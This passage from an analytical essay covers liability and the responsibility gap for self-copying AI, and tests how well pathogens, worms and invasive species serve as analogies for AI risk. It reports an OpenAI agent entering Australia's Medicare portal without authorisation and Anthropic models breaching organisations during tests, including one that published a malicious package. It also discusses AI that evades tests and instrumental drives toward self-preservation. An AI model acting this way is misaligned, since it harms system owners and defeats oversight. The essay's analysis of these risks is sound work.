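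If several people are liable for the same loss, many legal systems let the victim collect all of it from any one of them, who can then seek contributions from the others. Victims therefore don't have to work out exact shares. They will usually sue whoever has the most money, which here is the developer, even if the hobbyist was more at fault.

A developer's duty to recall a model is weakest when the weights are open, because nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The developer can still publish the signs of an infection and help defenders recognise the files. A duty to do this is most valuable if it begins as soon as the developer has good evidence of spread, before anyone has worked out who caused it.

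### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create cases in which nobody can justly be held responsible. On the traditional view, people answer for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. A programmer who writes every rule meets both conditions. If the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias thought that programmers were becoming creators of "software organisms", and that society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

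In *Engineering and Responsibility*, the computer scientist Bryson objects to describing engineered systems in biological terms at all. She argues that the power to engineer a system brings a different kind of responsibility from the one people have towards true evolution. On this view, engineers are responsible for what they build. Calling an agent "feral" could make its escape sound like a natural event, even though somebody chose its tools, permissions and tests.

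Other critics deny that the gap is inevitable. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether it arises depends on people's practices, because they can decide in advance who will answer for a system they do not fully understand. The law on things that escape from a person's land supports her view as far as compensation is concerned. *Rylands v Fletcher* made a mill owner pay for a flood that he had neither predicted nor carelessly caused, and his liability did not depend on moral blame.

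Matthias's problem is harder to dismiss when it comes to blame. In 2016, John Danaher described a version of it that he called the "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for serious harm but may find nobody who deserves it. A developer can test a system thoroughly, follow the best practice of the time, and still release a system that does something terrible. Making that developer pay compensation may be fair, but punishing them as a criminal probably isn't.

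Bryson's view also seems strongest when applied to engineering decisions. Suppose an agent's copies vary and spread for a hundred generations, and a harmful trait appears only in the last one. The developer did not design that trait, but can be blamed for letting the copying continue without supervision. Similarly, nobody designed the cane toads that now cross Australia faster than their ancestors did, but the people who released those ancestors took the risk that something would go wrong.

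### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent did not copy itself, but the case is a good test of who is responsible for an act that no person ordered. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one that lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent got into the Medicare portal without an account or password, read some of its internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

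OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and said that its models "took actions we did not intend".

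Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company more for the late and badly addressed warning than for the damage, which he called minor. His deputy, Richard Marles, accepted that the agent had started with "a benign task". He wanted a taskforce to examine what it means to gain unauthorised access "albeit in an unintended way" (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe*, 2026).

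Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. Morris plainly met both conditions, but no human at OpenAI appears to have met either, and an AI agent is not a legal person. Australian law can sometimes attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, but a prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI had such a culture.

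Nobody has tested the point in court. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation does not establish the article's claim that the agent broke no current law.

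The website's owner also bears some of the responsibility. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the portal was an old system and that Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion. The government then ordered departments to urgently review their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Weak security can reduce the damages a victim recovers for negligence, but it does not give anyone permission to enter the system.

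In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into such incidents. One recommendation is for agencies to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

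This would avoid the question of what the agent or its makers intended. Australia already uses a similar offence against companies whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials. The proposed offence is essentially negligence with a criminal penalty, so much would depend on what courts accept as reasonable steps. The proposal targets whoever develops the model. In the shopkeeper example, it could apply to the company that published the weights, and perhaps to the hobbyist, but not necessarily to the person who set the agent running.

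The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify a victim. Requiring companies to report incidents is easier to enforce than requiring them to foresee harm. OpenAI may not have been able to predict in June what its agent would do, but it knew by 12 August and waited another 29 days.

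### The package that escaped a test

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

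Calling the tests misconfigured places the fault in how people set them up. That seems more accurate than blaming the model, whatever explains its behaviour, because a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce attacks and the tester is responsible for containing them. The case resembles the calicivirus trial on Wardang Island, where scientists also meant to test something harmful and contain it. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on who is liable.

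If Anthropic were subject to a strict liability rule like the one in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the owners of the 15 systems would not need to show which setting was wrong or who chose it. Under negligence they would, and most of the evidence would be in Anthropic's records. Recalling a package by removing it from the library prevents new downloads but does not help machines that have already run it, so someone has to find their owners and tell them.

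## Which AI risk concerns do the three models capture, and which do they miss?

People who bring pathogens, worms or invasive species into debates about AI usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Things without beliefs, aims or plans have caused catastrophes by multiplying.
2. AI systems could share the features that made those catastrophes possible.
3. AI systems could therefore cause a catastrophe without having minds or goals.

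Smallpox alone is enough to establish the first step. The second is much harder, because it depends on which features did the damage.

### What the argument refutes

The smallpox virus threatened humanity without having intelligence, motivation, autonomy or agency. Searle wrote that superintelligent computers were no real danger because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). If he meant that nothing without a mind can threaten humanity, the virus is a counterexample.

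He may have meant only that computers will never rise up, in the sense of acting on their own motives. He did allow that people could program robots to kill. This narrower claim is consistent with the smallpox example, but it is much less reassuring, because a plague's lack of motives doesn't make it any less deadly.

Häggström also has a stronger argument against Searle than the chess program example. Searle accepted that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. A human can form a desire to wipe out humanity, so such a computer could form something that works like that desire and act on it. The argument from mindless catastrophe doesn't require even something that works like a desire, so it also applies if AI has no goals in any sense.

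A single counterexample can show that something is possible, but not how likely it is. The biological rates differ enormously. About 1,400 of perhaps a trillion microbial species are known to infect humans, or one in 700 million, while about 9.5% of established introduced species do known harm. Any probability for AI drawn from these figures would be determined by whether we compare a self-copying agent to a random microbe or to an established introduced species.

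In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, the philosopher Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Someone who gave the first a 50% chance and the second a 10% chance would put the risk at 5%. Pathogens, computer worms and invasive species can't be used to estimate either probability, but they show that lacking a mind is not enough to make the second one zero. They also suggest that AI could cause a catastrophe without becoming extremely powerful, since smallpox caused one without being powerful in any general sense.

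### How to test an analogy

The strength of an analogy depends on whether the shared features are relevant to the conclusion, so counting similarities is a poor test. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) says this analogy gives its conclusion very weak support. It illustrates the problem with counting similarities using an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Sameness of colour among swans follows the same logical rules as sameness of length among lines. If A matches B and B matches C, for instance, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that lines of the same length do too.

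In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished similarities between two cases from the relations within each case, such as one feature causing another. She argued that a good analogy transfers a causal relation, and that it fails if the new case lacks something essential to that relation. Paul Bartha's later version has two conditions. The familiar case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome, and there must be no critical disanalogy, meaning a difference that would break this connection in the new case.

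Hesse's demand for a known cause is probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, so he called for an experiment to test the prediction.

A similarity can weaken an argument from analogy. For example, AI agents resemble pathogens in that many of their attempts to spread fail, which is a reason to worry less about them. The same can happen when we argue that life on Mars is more plausible because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is more like Antarctica now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but cold hinders life, so this added similarity counts against finding life there today.

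The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) describes his view that each inference is "powered" by a local fact. For inferences about spread, that fact is the threshold of R = 1, which applies to both viruses and programs. The claim that self-copying AI could grow exponentially therefore hardly rests on analogy. But no general fact connects growth with harm, so that connection needs checking for each model.

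### Testing each model separately

**Pathogens.** A virus harms people by multiplying inside their bodies. AI copies multiply on computers, and a thousand of them on idle machines might cost nothing but electricity. The harm they did would depend on what the machines were for and what the copies did with them. This difference seriously weakens the inference from the plague that AI could kill a third of a continent, but not the inference that AI could spread before people noticed. It could also make AI more dangerous in some cases, because a pathogen that kills its host too quickly loses chances to spread, whereas an AI system that damaged something other than the computers it ran on might lose none.

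**Computer worms.** Worms are the closest of the three models, because a self-copying AI that spread over a network would itself be a computer worm. Past worms did damage because many machines shared a flaw and the program copied itself faster than people could patch them. The Toronto experiment reproduced this spread on a small scale. Compared with past worms, an AI worm would copy itself more slowly because of the model's size, but patching would be less effective because it could find new ways in. Worms have cost companies billions of dollars and disrupted hospitals, but they have never caused a death toll like a pandemic's, so an argument that an AI worm could kill millions would need a further step, such as a long failure of power or water supplies.

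Cane toads, an invasive species, are hard to get rid of because they feed and breed without help. Published model weights are also hard to get rid of, but an AI copy needs a computer that somebody owns and powers. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that AI could survive without people, but it still supports the claim that nobody could recall it, because people keep computers running for their own reasons and a copy could live on those machines much as rats live on stored grain. To keep AI systems from becoming self-sufficient, Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would forbid them to harvest energy directly from their surroundings, and global energy audits to detect any that did.

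### Concerns that the models capture

| Concern | Clear example | What carries over to AI | Where the comparison weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth that outruns the response | Slammer | Copies can multiply while people are still working out what is happening | An AI system that carries its own weights takes far longer to copy |
| Irreversible release | Cane toads | Nobody can recall published weights | A file on a disk does nothing until somebody runs it |
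| Shared vulnerabilities | The US maize crop of 1970 | Many agents run on the same few models, so one malicious prompt may work on most of them | A company can update a model on its own servers for every user at once |
| Harm as a by-product | Quolls that die after biting toads | An agent can overload other people's machines while doing its job | A capable agent may notice the harm and stop |
| No single off switch | Conficker | Many separate owners have to act | One company can shut down a model that runs only on its servers |

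A shared vulnerability can cause harm in many places at once even if nothing spreads between them. The maize crop needed a fungus to exploit its weakness. But if thousands of companies rely on one AI model and an update makes it worse at reading invoices, they all start making mistakes on the same day.

Computer worms are the best model for understanding speed and the lack of an off switch, and invasive species are the best model for what happens after a release. Pathogens add the most when the thing that spreads also varies, because the other two models are little help in understanding how a defence can select for variants that evade it.

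### Concerns that they miss or distort

**Deception under testing.** Mindless things can pass a test they should fail, as the Avida programs and the Swedish chlamydia variant did, but in both cases the evasion became common only through selection over many generations. A system that understood a test's purpose could evade the first one it was given. Someone who relied on these cases would expect to see failed attempts first, but there might be none.

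The three models do not capture **planning towards a goal**. A virus that meets an immune host fails, but a planner can look for another route, so several defences against blind replicators would not hold against a planner. The models also focus on the number of copies, whereas one copy of a planner in the right place may matter more than a million elsewhere.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) summarises the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that systems with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In a thought experiment attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

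A plague of rabbits might have similar results to Minsky's machine, since both consume whatever they can reach. But rabbits eat this way because ancestors that did so left more young, whereas Minsky's machine has no ancestors. Boudry and Friederich therefore keep the two arguments separate, noting that drives such as self-preservation could emerge in an AI system that natural selection had never shaped. A perfectly enforced ban on self-copying would prevent greedy replicators from evolving, but it would not make Minsky's machine any safer.

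**Gradual dependence on AI.** Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe with what she calls an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a partial precedent for this kind of risk. One large sell order, followed by selling from high-frequency trading programs, helped wipe almost $1 trillion off US share values, though prices rebounded within half an hour. Firms had installed these programs over several years because they were profitable. Since the programs had not copied themselves from firm to firm, the reproduction number does not apply to a case like this.

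An invasive species in its lag phase also becomes entrenched before anyone worries. However, companies pay for AI and reorganise their work around it, whereas few people want cane toads to spread, and eradicating rats from an island doesn't usually deprive anyone of something they need. Pandemics capture a small part of the accumulative worry, because some people died during COVID-19 when hospitals could no longer treat them for other conditions.

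**Misuse by people.** The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so its R among humans is close to zero, and the harm came from someone mailing the spores. Worms are a better model of misuse, because NotPetya's creators wanted to cause damage and made it copy itself to do so. Even so, the worm model tends to draw attention to the program rather than the attacker. A skilled attacker can supply all the planning that a capable AI system lacks. Lowering R does little to stop an attacker who can choose each target by hand, so controls on who can use the system and ordinary police work matter more.

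**Harm from AI that never copies itself.** *Dimensional Characterization* covers six catastrophic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. None of its example pathways requires an AI system to copy itself. It gives one historical precedent for each risk, and only two of the six involve a pathogen, a worm or an invasive species. Those two are the anthrax letters and Stuxnet, both of which people deliberately aimed at targets.

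Damage to the ozone layer shows that harm can occur without anyone intending it and without anything multiplying. It was caused by chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and a factory that stops making the gases adds no more of them to the air. Ending imports of cane toads could not solve the problem in Australia, because the toads already there kept breeding.

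### Is biorisk an unhelpful analogy?

Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences between biological and AI risks are more compelling than the similarities. He says pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and have been studied extensively. AI could also do harm through computers, infrastructure, courts, markets and politics, few of which evolved or were built to resist attack.

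He then compares countermeasures and institutions. By his rough estimate, the world spends tens of trillions of dollars a year on health and, at most, a few tens of millions on managing the risks of AI. A treaty bans biological weapons, laboratories have safety rules, and doctors know which diseases to report and to whom. He found nothing comparable for AI. This part of his case is becoming outdated, since Australia plans to make incident reports mandatory.

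All of these differences make AI look harder to deal with than disease, so they don't weaken the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe without a mind. But they make it less plausible that societies can control AI with the tools they learned to use against infections.

Some commenters thought Manheim had made biology sound too orderly. One pointed out that pathogens also attack farms and ecosystems. Manheim replied that other hosts are much like humans in having static, well-adapted bodies. The amphibian chytrid fungus is a strong counterexample, because many of the frogs it killed were not adapted to it. Another commenter doubted that any immunologist would call the field well understood. An expert asked whether a new vaccine would make the immune system attack the patient's own body would probably say to run the tests. Manheim conceded the uncertainty but answered that biologists at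 least have trusted tests, however expensive, while nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it. This seems right about the most capable systems, though developers can learn a good deal by first testing a model in isolation.

A commenter named Steve made a deeper objection, that it is meaningless to ask whether the differences outweigh the similarities in general. His example was that he and Manheim are very alike if the subject is the human heart, but probably unlike if it is taste in films. A difference matters only if it undermines the particular point someone is making. Under Bartha's test, too, a disanalogy is critical only in relation to a conclusion.

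Manheim agreed that careful people can separate the similarities from the differences, but said that many don't. He didn't object to saying that COVID-19 showed the need to act early against exponential growth, but he did object to sweeping claims, such as that AI needs to be regulated like pathogens. By the end, the disagreement was mainly about what to tell the public. One commenter found a brief comparison the fastest way to explain the risk to a beginner, and Steve argued that nobody can explain anything without analogies. Manheim thought these shortcuts had begun to mislead people.

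Steve is right about the logic, and Manheim's worry about how people use the comparison is also reasonable. Someone who hears only "AI is like a virus" may think of fever, mutation and a vaccine. A speaker can address both concerns by stating the specific similarity, as in "AI is like a virus in that closing one laboratory won't stop it once it has spread", which is a claim that someone can check.

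### Does the comparison make AI seem too wild?

The opposite worry is that these comparisons make AI seem more untamed than it is. Nobody designed smallpox, whereas developers choose an AI system's training data, test it, sell it to customers who want it to be useful, and withdraw it if it embarrasses them. Somebody who compares AI to a virus could have compared it to a sheepdog, and may have chosen the virus because it is frightening. Boudry and Friederich argue for treating today's AI as domesticated, and Bryson complains that biological language hides engineers' decisions.

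One remedy is to look at the whole class, not just its most alarming members. Most software does not spread by itself, and fewer than 10% of the computer viruses known to IBM in the early 1990s had ever appeared in an incident. On that record, a new program is very unlikely to become the next NotPetya. These figures are a weaker guide to the risk from a program built to spread, or one that can work out how to.

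Engineering is also weaker protection than it sounds. The Morris worm was written by hand, and its author still lost control of it. In one respect a modern AI model is less engineered than that worm, because developers train its behaviour into billions of weights instead of writing it out. Developers have far more control over a model than anyone has over a wild virus, but they have most of that control before release. Comparing AI to a sheepdog would mislead people about what happens after release, because an AI model, unlike a dog, can leave copies of itself on strangers' computers.

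### Where two opposed readers can agree

People who deny that AI has goals cannot dismiss the risk of catastrophe on that basis. They have the same reasons as everyone else to want faster patching, a tested way to shut systems down and limits on self-copying. They can still think the danger is small, or that fraud and job losses deserve more attention.

Writers who use these models should also say which kind of goal they think the AI lacks. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* calls goal-directedness a vague concept, and doubts that the kind businesses want implies "a zealous drive to control the universe". Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* uses a less demanding definition, in which an autonomous goal-directed entity sets its own goals and tries to achieve them, possibly as steps towards goals that people gave it. An agent that is told to keep a shop running and decides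 that it needs other people's computers would fit this definition.

Someone who thinks goals are the main danger can accept every recorded case of harm from pathogens, worms and invasive species and change their view very little. They see copying as one of many things a planning system might do to achieve its goals, and think a system that stayed on one server could be just as dangerous. They will put more effort into finding out what goals AI systems have, and regard limits on copying as useful but insufficient.

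People who disagree widely about the risk from AI goals can still agree on what to fund first. Suppose two people both put the risk of a catastrophe from goalless self-copying AI at 1%, but one puts the risk from AI with dangerous goals at 0.1% and the other at 10%. If spending $1 million on containment would remove a tenth of the copying risk, it would lower the total risk by 0.1 percentage points. If spending the same amount on studying AI goals would remove one two-hundredth of the goal risk, it would lower the total by 0.0005 points on the first person's estimate and 0.05 on the second's, so both should fund containment first. If the research would instead remove a fiftieth of the goal risk, the reduction on the second person's estimate would be 0.2 points, and only that person should fund the research first.
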